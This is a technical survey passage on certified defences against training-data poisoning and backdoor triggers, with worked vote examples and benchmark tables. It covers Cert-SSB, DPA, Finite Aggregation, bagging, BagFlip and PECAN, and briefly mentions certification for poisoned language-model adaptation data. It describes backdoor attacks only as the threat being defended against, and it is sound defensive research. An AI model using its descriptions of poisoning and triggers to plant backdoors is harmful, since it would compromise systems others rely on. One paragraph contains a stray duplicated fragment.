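One value of σ may not suit every image. Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cert-SSB* that a single noise level makes sense only if all images are equally far from the decision boundary, where a model's prediction changes. They measured this distance for 2,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Most were within 0.3 of the boundary, but many were much further away. They also trained models at noise levels from 0 to 1 and followed three training images from each dataset. One image's radius kept growing with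 the noise, another's levelled off at a σ of around 0.6 to 0.8, and a third's shrank until the models misclassified it. Three images per dataset are limited evidence, but we would expect such differences from the formula.

Cert-SSB therefore gives each image its own σ. It starts with a model trained at a fixed noise level and adjusts each image's σ step by step to increase the estimated radius. It then adds noise at these levels, trains the base models and combines their predictions by vote, much as RAB does. Qiao and colleagues report better certified performance than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

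The Gaussian bound no longer applies directly if the noise levels depend on the data. In the guessing game, both datasets had the same amount of noise. Now removing the poison also changes the noise levels, which gives the player an extra clue. Qiao and colleagues therefore store the region that each certificate covers and adjust the regions so that those of different inputs do not overlap.

This keeps the answers consistent within each region, but a certificate against poisoning must also account for changes to the training data. The defender calculates the noise levels from data that the attacker may have altered, and clean data would have produced different levels. Separating the regions around test inputs does not by itself solve this problem, so prospective users should check most carefully how the proof handles it. Choosing a single σ before seeing the data avoids the problem.

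### Adding noise to the labels

The certificate of Wang and colleagues covers false labels because they added noise to the labels as well as the pixels. They flipped each black or white pixel and each label with 10% probability, so a typical noisy copy of their small training set had about 7,840 of its 78,400 pixels and ten of its labels flipped.

Sampling again limited the radius. At this noise level, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 models cannot certify more than two changes. More noise would raise this limit but make the digits harder to read.

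Rosenfeld and colleagues got much further by adding noise only to the labels, because they did not have to sample. Rosenfeld, the lead author, calls retraining a network for each of thousands of noise samples "wildly intractable" in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020). The team instead used a fixed network to turn images into features and fitted a linear classifier to those features by least squares. With two classes coded 0 and 1, this classifier computes a weighted sum of the training labels and predicts class 1 if the sum is at least one half. The weights depend on the images but not on the labels.

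If each label flips independently with probability q, the weighted sum becomes a sum of independent random terms. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits how often such a sum falls on the wrong side of one half. This gives a lower bound p on the winner's share without training a single extra model, and the certificate has no chance of failure from sampling. In its simpler form, it covers r label flips as long as:

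r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

The benefit is clearest on Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Against an undefended model, attacks with at most 23 label flips could succeed on more than 99% of the test images. With q = 0.0001, Rosenfeld and colleagues certified 81.3% of the test images as correct against 23 flips. By the simpler formula, this certificate requires the losing class to have a share of less than one in 10¹⁸⁴. No realistic number of sampled models could establish a share that small, and 1,000 unanimous models would not certify an image against even a single flip at this q. The team needed high-precision arithmetic for such small numbers, and the computation quickly became impractical for values of q below 0.0001.

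Results on other datasets were more modest. On CIFAR-10, with q = 0.12, half of the test images had correct predictions certified against up to 175 label flips, or 0.35% of the training labels. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. Rosenfeld reports 75% certified accuracy with 4% of the labels flipped, while the undefended network did worse than guessing.

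Choosing q involves the same trade-off as choosing σ, and the best value varies widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, a high q left the predictions little better than chance, and the team found that they could certify more images with less noise. They concluded that a classifier that is sensitive to false labels needs a smaller q. On Dogfish, lowering q hardly changed clean accuracy but greatly increased certified accuracy. Clean accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to the right amount of label noise, so the defender has to compare the certificates.

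The defence by Rosenfeld and colleagues certifies against false labels, but its proof does not cover backdoors that change the training images. The proof assumes that those images are fixed, and changing one changes the weights in the sum. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest otherwise, because they treat an altered image that keeps its label as equivalent to a false label. RAB covers changed images but assumes that the labels are fixed. Neither certificate covers the ordinary backdoor attack, which adds a trigger and a false label to the same image.

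### Adding noise to the model

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or banks, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own data and sends the resulting parameter changes to a server, which averages them. An attacker who controls a participant can train on backdoored examples and multiply its changes so that they outweigh everyone else's.

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defends against this by adding noise to the parameters. After each round, the server scales the averaged parameters down if they exceed a set size, adds Gaussian noise, and sends the result back to the participants. After the last round, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model and takes a vote of their predictions. This requires training only one model, instead of the 1,000 that RAB trains separately.

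CRFL makes this saving but is less general than RAB. RAB's proof works for any training algorithm because RAB adds noise to the data before training starts. CRFL adds noise afterwards, so its proof has to limit how far poisoned examples can shift the parameters. Xie and colleagues could do this only for models whose training loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley where training can settle. Deep networks do not have convex losses. The experiments used logistic regression, a simple linear model, on handwritten characters and loan records.

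The radius also depends on facts about the attack that the server cannot observe: the number of malicious participants, the share of poisoned examples in their training batches, and the factor by which they multiply their model updates. The formula assumes that they all attack in one round and behave honestly afterwards, so that later rounds of clean training weaken the backdoor. The team's calculation of one constant in the formula, for logistic regression, covers only attacks that change inputs and leave labels unchanged, which is the same limitation as in RAB.

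More noise during training gave larger radii and lower accuracy here too. Larger models can lose much of their accuracy. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), the noise needed to stop a later attack in most rounds reduced the shared model's accuracy on its main task by nearly half.

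## Splitting the training data and choosing how many parts

Noise-based defences can cover only faint changes to the training images. A partition defence certifies robustness to a limited number of inserted or deleted examples, whatever they contain, so it covers the ordinary backdoor attack, which puts a bright trigger and a false label on the same image. But each base model has to learn from a small share of the data.

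### Deep Partition Aggregation step by step

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the first partition defence, has one main setting: the number of parts, k.

1. The defender turns each training image into a whole number with a hash function, a fixed rule that always gives the same number for the same image. Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. The defender divides this number by k, and the remainder decides which of the k parts the image joins.
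3. The defender trains one base model on each part, after sorting the images and fixing the random seed, so that the same set of images always produces the same model.
4. The base models vote on each test image. The class with the most votes wins, even without a majority, and a tie goes to the class that comes first in a fixed list.

The hash must use only the image itself. If the defender instead assigned images to parts in turn, one inserted image would shift every later image into a different part and could change all k models.

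No other information may pass between the parts. Programs that train image classifiers usually rescale the pixels first, using constants such as the average brightness of the training set. The code that Levine and Feizi started from calculated these constants over the whole dataset, even when it trained a network on a small subset. One poisoned image could then have changed every base model slightly, which would have invalidated the proof, so they calculated the constants separately for each part.

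The certificate already assumes that every poisoned image lands where it does the most harm, so it holds even if an attacker who knows the hash adjusts a few pixels to steer an image into a chosen part. Wenxiao Wang and Feizi, in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, nevertheless use a randomly weighted sum of the pixels, which is harder to manipulate.

### Why the radius is half the margin

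Suppose class c wins with n_c votes and a rival class c′ has n_c′. If the attacker inserts or deletes r examples, the contents of at most r parts change. The remaining base models receive exactly the same data as before, so they cast the same votes. At worst, c loses r votes and c′ gains r. The winner stays the same as long as

n_c − r ≥ n_c′ + r + t,

where t is 1 if c′ would win a tie and 0 if c would. Solving for r gives the largest budget that this rival cannot overcome:

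r = ⌊(n_c − n_c′ − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The certified radius is the smallest such r over all the rival classes.

Suppose that, of 100 base models classifying a stop sign, 62 vote "stop", 30 vote "speed limit" and eight vote for other signs. The gap is 32, so switching 16 votes from "stop" to "speed limit" ties the count at 46. The radius is 16 if "stop" wins ties and 15 if "speed limit" does. If the attacker edits images in place, the radius falls to eight or seven, respectively, because each edit counts twice.

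Unlike RAB's certificate, this one cannot fail because of sampling, since the k models are the whole ensemble rather than a sample from a larger one. But it covers only changes to the training data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines DPA with noise on the test input to cover changes to both.

The proof does not require the examples to be images or to be independent of one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to graphs, such as networks of linked documents. The hash assigns each link to a part according to the features of the two nodes it joins. Those features have to be clean, because an attacker who changed one node's features could move many links to different parts at once.

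The largest possible gap is k, when the vote is unanimous, so the radius cannot exceed k/2. This limit rises in proportion to the number of models, whereas under Gaussian noise ten times as many models raised it by less than a third. But in DPA, adding models leaves less data for each. The earlier attack that put white squares on 100 of 50,000 images amounts to 200 insertions and deletions. To certify robustness against it, the defender would need at least 400 base models that all agree, each trained on about 125 images.

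### What smaller parts cost

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset. The median radius is the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one base model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
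| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

With 1,000 parts, CIFAR-10 has no median radius because the vote is wrong on more than half of the images before any attack.

Voting corrects many of the base models' errors. On MNIST, base models that misclassified half of the digits still produced an ensemble that was 93% accurate, because the wrong votes for each digit were spread over nine classes and the correct votes all went to one. Voting helps less on CIFAR-10, where the classes are harder to tell apart and the models presumably make more of the same mistakes.

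Using more parts raises the maximum possible radius, but on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs it lowered the median radius as well as the accuracy. The radius is half the number of parts times the winning class's lead as a share of the vote, so splitting the data further raises the radius only if the lead shrinks by a smaller factor than the number of parts grows. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 parts, a factor of 2.5, reduced the median image's lead from about 75% of the vote to 34%, a factor of 2.2, so the radius rose slightly. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts, a factor of five, reduced the lead from about 36% to 4%, a factor of nine, so the radius fell.

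Because the traffic sign dataset has 43 classes, the number of images per class in each part becomes too small especially quickly as k increases. A part contains about 18 images of each sign when k is 50 and about nine when k is 100, and this halving reduced clean accuracy by 33 points.

The median can still be a poor guide for a defender with a particular budget. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, reran DPA on CIFAR-10 and reported certified accuracy at several budgets. Using 50 parts gave slightly higher certified accuracy than 250 at a budget of 10 (46.44% against 44.31%), but much lower accuracy at a budget of 20 (19.36% against 34.01%). With 250 parts, DPA also certified 13.55% of images at a budget of 50, which is twice the largest budget that 50 parts can certify.

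The same team checked how much these figures understate the robustness of the test set as a whole. With 50 parts, they found that at least 68.79% of the CIFAR-10 test images stay correct under any single insertion or deletion, compared with the image-by-image figure of 67.85%. The difference is less than one percentage point, at least for this smallest possible attack.

### A thousand classes

Wang and Feizi tested DPA on a much larger dataset, ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They measured top-1 accuracy, which requires the right class to win the vote, and easier measures such as top-100 accuracy, which only requires it to be among the first hundred. For the easier measures, each base model votes for as many classes as the measure allows, such as its best hundred guesses for top-100 accuracy. The second column below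 follows from the k/2 ceiling.

| Parts | Highest possible radius | Top-1, one base model | Top-1, vote | Top-100, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 0 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 97.03% |
| 3 | 1 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 92.70% |
| 4 | 2 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 91.95% |
| 7 | 3 | 18.56% | 25.96% | 88.72% |
| 9 | 4 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 86.85% |
| 16 | 8 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 83.17% |

Splitting the training data into three parts lowers top-1 accuracy by 16.6 points, and the resulting certificate covers at most one poisoned image in 1.28 million. With 16 parts, accuracy falls by 34 points and the certificate covers at most eight poisoned images. DPA also blocked some much larger attacks in the team's tests, but there is no proof that it will always do so.

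Almost all of the drop to 32% must come from splitting the data. The base models in these ensembles were also narrower than the undefended network, to save computing time, but a single network as narrow as those in the four-part ensemble reached 50.72% when trained on all the data, less than two points below the wider network.

Wang and Feizi describe the losses in top-100 accuracy as fairly marginal and see potential for the method on large datasets with coarse categories. The losses look bigger when measured as errors. The share of images whose correct class was not among the top 100 predictions rose from 3.0% to 7.3% with three parts and to 16.8% with 16. A defender who accepts these error rates would still be protected against only a handful of poisoned images.

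### How many parts the data can support

Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of parts, k, using the data-to-complexity ratio N/n, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of examples one base model needs to come close to the target accuracy. The defender can use up to about N/n parts. To find n, the defender trains single models on smaller and smaller fractions of the data until the accuracy is too low. This takes much less computation than training whole ensembles.

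Suppose the target on ImageNet is 80% top-100 accuracy. A single model trained on a seventh of the data reached 81.20%, and one trained on a ninth reached 77.33%, so the rule gives seven parts. But seven models voting together reached 88.72%, and 16 still exceeded the target at 83.17%. The rule is conservative because it ignores the accuracy gained by voting. Wang and Feizi justify this by noting that voting adds little when the ensemble is already accurate, but MNIST is a clear exception. A defender who wanted 90% accuracy there would have rejected 3,000 parts because the base models were right only half the time, yet the vote reached 93%.

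The rule sets an upper limit on k, and the poison budget sets a lower one. A certificate for r insertions and deletions needs at least 2r parts, and usually many more, because votes are rarely unanimous. If 2r is well above N/n, no choice of k will work. For example, a budget of 200 on CIFAR-10 would leave each model with at most 125 images, and in the table above, models with 200 images each were right only 35% of the time. The defender must then accept a smaller budget, collect more data, or find a way for the models to learn from fewer examples.

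### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that no defence can escape this limit. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method classifies that input correctly with a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that, for any defence and any training set of N examples, an attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed can reduce the defence to guessing by changing about N/n examples, up to a constant factor. The conjecture excludes methods that ignore the data, such as always answering "stop".

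They proved it in two simple cases. The first is pure memorisation, where the task consists of m inputs and knowing the label of one doesn't help predict the label of another. A learner needs on the order of m random examples before the relevant input is likely to appear. A training set of size N contains about N/m copies of that input, and an attacker who changes those copies controls the answer. The second case is the opposite extreme, where the inputs already fall into perfectly separate groups and the learner only has to learn each group's label.

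They also give a more general argument. Let U and V be two possible data sources with different correct answers on the test input. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Telling U from V with a fixed confidence takes at least on the order of 1/δ examples. An attacker who changes δN of the N training examples on average can make a dataset from U look exactly like one from V, and then no method can tell which answer is right. As δ shrinks, learning the right answer takes more examples, and the attacker needs to change fewer of them.

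This argument does not settle the general case, because some problems need far more than 1/δ examples. Suppose a coin lands on one side 51% of the time, and the task is to work out which side it favours. About 2,500 flips are enough to be right 84% of the time. With a million recorded flips, N/n is 400, but the favoured side leads by about 20,000, so an attacker would have to reverse about 10,000 flips to create a tie. The gap between N/n and the number of flips an attacker must reverse grows proportionally larger as the coin gets closer to fair, so no constant factor can account for it. The conjecture seems to need a further condition, perhaps that clean data clearly favour one answer.

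*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) raises another concern, which is that the conjecture treats each test input separately and so may overestimate an attacker who wants to spoil many inputs with one poisoned dataset.

Where the conjecture holds, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. If the defender makes N/n parts of n examples each, the base models are usually right and the winning class leads by a fixed share of the votes, so the radius is a fixed share of N/n. A constant factor can still matter a great deal in practice, for example by raising the number of poisoned images tolerated from ten to 30. But reducing n is a more direct way to increase the radius.

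### Learning more from each image

Data augmentation can reduce n by training a model on altered copies of its images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. In the same paper, Wang, Levine and Feizi replaced DPA's simple augmentation with AutoAugment, a published set of stronger augmentations. Their base models then matched the old accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on the traffic signs. They increased the number of parts accordingly, and the tolerated budget roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy.

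The augmentation may not account for all of the improvement, because the new base models also trained for 600 to 1,000 passes over their data instead of 200, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate.

A defender who uses these recipes must also trust the data they came from. AutoAugment found them by searching on image datasets, and one of the recipes for CIFAR-10 came from CIFAR-10 itself. If an attacker had poisoned that dataset before the search, the recipe could have carried the attacker's influence into every part. A recipe from ImageNet gave about the same improvement, so a defender can avoid the problem by using a recipe from unrelated data.

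The team also used the conjecture to explain why nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by a vote among the most similar training images, had tolerated much more poison than DPA when the required clean accuracy was low. If DPA is nearly optimal, they reasoned, these classifiers must do better because they can learn from fewer examples. When the team gave DPA's base models the same hand-designed image features and a similar nearest-neighbour rule, DPA became about as robust.

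### Getting more out of the votes

DPA's proof assumes that every poisoned example takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. Finite Aggregation, from the other 2022 paper by Wang, Levine and Feizi, instead counts the votes that the poisoned examples could affect. The defender splits the data into kd small groups and gives each group to d different base models. There are kd models, and each still learns from 1/k of the data.

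With k = 50 and d = 16, there are 800 models, and one poisoned example reaches 16 of them. The defender knows which 16 and how they voted. Suppose ten voted "stop", four "speed limit" and two "warning". If all 16 now vote "speed limit", the gap between "stop" and "speed limit" shrinks by 22, two for each of the ten and one for each of the two. The four that already voted "speed limit" don't change it. Under DPA's assumption, the gap would shrink by 32. The defender calculates this reduction for every group and adds up the largest ones until the total could close the gap.

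This raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs, with the same clean accuracy as DPA. It requires no new trust assumptions, but it needs d times as many models, and the gain from the extra models can be small. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, using 32 times as many models increased the radius for 38% of the test images, by an average of 1.18. On MNIST, the radius increased for 58% of the images, by an average of about 18. Poison is wasted when it affects models that already vote wrong. When a vote is nearly unanimous there are few such models, so the ceiling of k/2 doesn't change.

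DPA also ignores part of what each model has learned. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the scores each model gives to every class, rather than only its top choice. The first round is an ordinary vote, which selects two finalists. In the second, every model votes for whichever finalist it scores higher, so models that first chose another class also affect which finalist wins.

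Suppose 50 models cast 23 votes for "stop", 15 for "speed limit" and 12 for "warning", and "stop" wins ties. DPA's radius is four. If nine of the 12 "warning" models prefer "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" wins the run-off 32 to 18. An attacker would have to switch eight votes to reverse that result directly.

But the attacker has other options, which make the certificate harder to compute. The attacker can eliminate "stop" in the first round by lifting both rivals above it. Switching seven votes can lower "stop" to 16 and raise the rivals to 17 each. The attacker can also replace "speed limit" in the final with a stronger opponent, which may involve taking votes away from the runner-up. The certificate has to cover all of these options, so the radius here is six, still 50% larger than DPA's.

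A run-off needs no extra training. Adding one to DPA raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on the traffic signs. The gains are largest at large budgets. Clean accuracy falls slightly because the second round includes models that misclassified the image in the first.

At an anonymous reviewer's suggestion, Rezaei and colleagues also trained several networks on each part with different random seeds and averaged their scores. An attacker who reaches one part still controls one vote, but each vote is more reliable. With 50 parts and 32 networks per part, this method combined with the run-off certified 47.61% of CIFAR-10 test images against 20 insertions or deletions. Finite Aggregation with the same number of networks certified 19.93%.

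That is the largest improvement in the paper, but it should be read with some caution. The run-off accounts for at most 3.7 points of it. With 16 networks per part, the figure was only 27.47%. Averaging another 16 seems unlikely to add 20 points, since the same doubling changed the result on the traffic signs by less than half a point. Some other difference in training probably contributed.

### Random samples instead of fixed parts

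In DPA, the number of models determines how much data each one gets. Bagging, a much older method for making classifiers more accurate, lets the defender choose the two separately. The defender draws a random sample of s examples for each base model, and these samples may overlap. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging also gives a certificate.

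A sample avoids all the poison with probability (1 − r/N)^s if the attacker has edited r of the N training examples. Suppose the attacker edits 100 of the 60,000 MNIST images and each model receives 100 images. Then 15.4% of the models see at least one poisoned image. In the worst case all of them switch from the winner to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than twice that, or 30.7 percentage points. In general, the condition is:

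lead > 2(1 − (1 − r/N)^s)

The bound is tight, meaning no larger radius can be certified without some assumption about how the base models learn. As in DPA, smaller samples are less likely to contain poison, but they also make each model less accurate.

This formula uses the lead that infinitely many models would give, so a defender with 1,000 models has to estimate it cautiously, as in RAB. Jia and colleagues also divide the error rate among all 10,000 test images and all the classes. When the lead is 50% to 20%, these precautions together reduce it by about 16 percentage points.

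, these precautions take about 16 points off a lead of 50% to 20%.

Whether bagging or DPA certifies more images depends on whether the attacker edits training images or inserts and deletes them. On MNIST, bagging certified 91.1% of test images against 100 edits. DPA with 1,200 parts certified 92.11% against 100 insertions or deletions but 86.45% against 100 edits, because each edit counts as two changes. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Levine and Feizi compared DPA with bagging and a similar random method. DPA certified more than 46% of images at a budget of ten changes and about 34% at 20, while the random methods certified less than 40% and 25%. The comparison is fair for insertions, which they regard as the most practical threat. Against ten edits, DPA certifies only the 34%, so its advantage may disappear.

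Unlike DPA, bagging works with training methods that give different results on every run, but its certificates have a small chance of being false. That chance is harder to control in a deployed system than on a benchmark, because the error rate has to cover an open-ended stream of inputs.

### Sharing what the attacker cannot touch

The largest gains come from letting all the base models learn from data the defender trusts. In the label-flip version of DPA, for example, one network learns general visual features from all the unlabelled images, and each base model fits a simple classifier to those features using only its own share of the labels.

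On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 1,000 lowered clean accuracy only from 90.89% to 89.02%, compared with 44.52% for ordinary DPA with 1,000 parts. The median radius rose from 25 label flips to 392. With 50 parts it had already reached its maximum of k/2, so it was limited mainly by the number of models rather than their accuracy.

Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case of this on the MNIST digits 1 and 7. They sorted the 13,007 unlabelled images into two clusters and gave each base model a single label (n = 1 in the Lethal Dose Conjecture), which was enough for it to guess which cluster was which digit. The vote was correct on 95.5% of test images, and all of those correct predictions had a certificate against 5,952 false labels, or 45.8% of the training set.

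A defender who knows how the base models learn can certify a larger radius. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses this knowledge to drop the assumption that one false label is enough to change a model's vote. In the vote of 62 to 30, suppose that each model would change its vote only at the third false label. The attacker has to switch 17 models to win, which would take 51 false labels, so the radius would be 50 instead of 16.

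If the attacker can also change the images, the trusted data must come from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues combined bagging with OpenAI's pretrained image encoder, and their certificate does not cover changes to the encoder's own training data. The average radius below includes only correctly classified images, so it cannot be compared with the medians for DPA.

| Dataset | Accuracy, trained from scratch | Accuracy, with the encoder | Average radius, from scratch | Average radius, with the encoder |
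|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 56.6% | 90.7% | 20.7 | 359.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 7.2% | 62.9% | 0.06 | 19.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the encoder raised the average radius to about 0.7% of the training set. A simple classifier on top of the same encoder reached 95.4% accuracy without bagging, so bagging lowered accuracy by less than five points. On Tiny-ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by about 12 points, but the method had been close to useless there without the encoder.

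On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour voting on the encoder's features gave an even larger average radius of 929 examples, with an accuracy of 86.5%. One poisoned image can replace at most one of the neighbours that vote on a given test image, whereas in bagging it can end up in the samples of several base models.

Recent work routinely starts from pretrained models. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) certifies classifiers built by adapting such models with a few labelled examples, and includes DPA in its comparisons. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies partitioning to text generation, with 20 language models trained on separate parts of a preference dataset that vote on each successive piece of text. In both cases the poison budget covers only the adaptation data, so the defender has to trust what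 the pretrained model learned earlier.

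## Certifying against the poison and the trigger together

A partition defence limits how many base models the poison can affect, but every base model receives the trigger in the test input. A joint certificate must therefore also show that the trigger would change the votes of only a few unpoisoned base models.

### BagFlip

BagFlip, the method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, combines bagging with random noise in both the training data and the test input.

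1. The defender sorts the values of each feature into a few categories. On MNIST, every pixel becomes black or white.
2. For each base model, the defender draws k training examples at random, with repeats allowed.
3. The defender changes each feature of these examples to another category with a fixed probability, such as 20%. If the attacker might change labels, the defender randomly changes some of those too.
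4. The defender trains one base model on each noisy sample. The experiments used 1,000 models.
5. At test time, each base model classifies its own noisy copy of the input, and the majority wins.

Ordinary bagging treats every sample that contains a poisoned example as lost. In BagFlip, a sample with an altered pixel could also have come from clean data if the noise flipped that pixel. The proof groups the possible samples by how many poisoned examples they contain and by how much closer they are to the poisoned data than to the clean data. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which RAB also uses, then gives the worst case. The defender searches for the largest number of poisoned examples at which the winning label keeps its majority.

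This helps a lot when each edit is tiny. With no trigger and one altered pixel per poisoned digit, BagFlip certified 46.2% of MNIST test images against edits to 1% of the training set, or 600 digits, while bagging with samples of the same size certified none. When the attacker could alter the digits in any way, bagging did better, because the noise lowers accuracy.

The trigger is harder to hide because it is in every test image. Suppose there are two classes, no poison and a 20% flip probability, and the attacker turns one black test pixel white. The base models now see a white pixel 80% of the time instead of 20%. If all the wrong votes came from copies with a white pixel, the number of wrong votes would quadruple. The certificate therefore holds only if fewer than 12.5% of the original votes were wrong. The limit is 3.1% for a two-pixel trigger and 0.3% for a five-pixel trigger. Even a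 unanimous vote from 1,000 models is not enough to establish a share as small as 0.3% at the usual error rate of one in a thousand.

The published results against backdoors all use a one-pixel trigger. The fourth column below shows certified accuracy when the attacker adds the trigger but no poison.

| Classes | Flip probability | Clean accuracy | Certified, trigger only | Certified, trigger and poison |
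|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 5% | 97% | 81% | 60% (65 poisoned images) |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 10% | 97% | 72% | 46% (65 poisoned images) |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 20% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.6% (380 poisoned images) |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 30% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 91.9% (380 poisoned images) |
| Two CIFAR-10 classes | 20% | 73.1% | 16.8% | 6.8% (20 poisoned images) |
| Two CIFAR-10 classes | 30% | 71.7% | 41.0% | 29.2% (20 poisoned images) |

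On the CIFAR-10 classes, a one-pixel trigger lowers certified accuracy by 56 points at the lower noise level and 31 at the higher one, even when the attacker has poisoned nothing. Part of the drop is probably because Zhang and colleagues sort CIFAR-10 features into four categories instead of two. With four categories, the noise produces the attacker's value less often, so the trigger can multiply the wrong votes by 12 at a flip probability of 20% and by seven at 30%.

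None of these certificates covers an ordinary backdoor with a one-pixel trigger and a false label, because that attack makes two changes to each poisoned image. For digits 1 and 7, the certificates allow the attacker to change either one pixel or the label of each poisoned image, and in the other rows only one pixel. In the last four rows, 10% of the training images already contained a backdoor. This is far more than the certified budgets, so the certificates do not extend to the clean training sets.

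On CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, BagFlip certified nothing, even at a poison budget of zero. On the full MNIST dataset, it could certify some digits against a one-pixel trigger combined with edits to up to 1.63% of the training set. Without the trigger, it certified 5% of the digits against edits to 2.5% of the training set.

### PECAN

A year later, Zhang and colleagues published PECAN, which replaces the noise with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed trigger can change a network's prediction.

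1. The defender splits the training data into parts with a hash function, as in DPA, and trains one network on each part.
2. When a test input arrives, the defender runs the verifier on every network. A network abstains if the verifier cannot prove that its answer is safe from the trigger.
3. The defender counts N₁ proven votes for the winning class, N₂ proven votes for the runner-up and N₃ abstentions.
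4. The certified radius, in insertions and deletions, is

r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋

where t adjusts for ties, as in DPA's formula. If the number inside the brackets is negative, there is no certificate.

The formula assumes that the trigger makes every abstaining network vote for the runner-up. Each poisoned example can move one more vote from the winner to the runner-up. The remaining votes cannot change, because those networks were trained on clean data and the verifier has proved that the trigger cannot alter their predictions.

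In an earlier example, 100 base models cast 62 votes for "stop", 30 for "speed limit" and eight for other signs, which gave DPA a radius of 16. If the verifier fails on 12 of the "stop" models, four of the "speed limit" models and two of the others, then N₁ is 50, N₂ is 26 and N₃ is 18, and the radius falls to three. Each unproven vote for "stop" narrows the gap by two, just as a poisoned one does, but an unproven vote for "speed limit" doesn't change the gap because it already counted against "stop".

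PECAN limits the size of the trigger only in the test input. The poisoned examples can contain anything, including bright patches and false labels, so the certificate covers an ordinary backdoor as long as the trigger is small enough for the verifier. The defender can also choose a verifier to suit the kind of trigger. PECAN's certificates, like DPA's, cannot fail because of sampling.

Zhang and colleagues mainly used a verifier called CROWN-IBP. It calculates a range for each neuron that contains every value the neuron could take under an allowed trigger, and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. CROWN-IBP is sound, meaning it never certifies falsely, but it is incomplete. Because the ranges are wider than necessary, it fails to certify some networks that are robust. The team also trained the networks to keep these ranges narrow.

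The malware experiments show most clearly how much the trigger reduces certified accuracy. Each column below shows the share of clean test files with a correct, certified answer. The poison budget is 600 altered programs out of 600,000, and the trigger may change one, two or three features.

| Features in the trigger | Poison only (DPA) | Trigger only (CROWN-IBP) | Both (PECAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
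| 1 | 76.7% | 76.9% | 72.6% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 70.6% | 66.4% |
| 3 | 79.1% | 62.0% | 42.4% |

Adding a one-feature trigger to the threat DPA certifies against lowers accuracy by four points, and adding a three-feature trigger lowers it by 37. Some of this loss may come from the special training rather than the trigger. DPA's figures vary because each trigger size has its own poisoned training set.

The poison budget allows few failed proofs. With 3,000 parts, altering 600 programs counts as 1,200 insertions and deletions, so the winner must lead by 2,400 votes. In a two-class task, at least 2,700 networks must therefore give the right answer and pass the verifier.

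An undefended network classified about 98% of the clean files correctly. For the three-feature trigger, PECAN classified 89.2% correctly if it always answered, so most of the fall to 42.4% comes from files that it classified correctly but could not certify. Using the uncertified answers raised the attack success rate on malware carrying the trigger from 2.2% to 25.5%. When it could abstain, PECAN gave no answer for 68% of that malware.

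PECAN certified 2.2% of the triggered malware as harmless, but this does not show that the backdoor worked, for the same reason that DPA's errors on this attack do not.

The results for images with larger patches are much weaker evidence of how much accuracy joint certification loses. Zhang and colleagues combined PECAN with a patch detector that has an adjustable threshold, and at a threshold of 1 PECAN becomes ordinary DPA. On two classes of CIFAR-10, they set the threshold to 0.99, and certified accuracy on clean images was 69.6%, against 70.0% for DPA. On MNIST they set it to 1, so the two methods had identical results.

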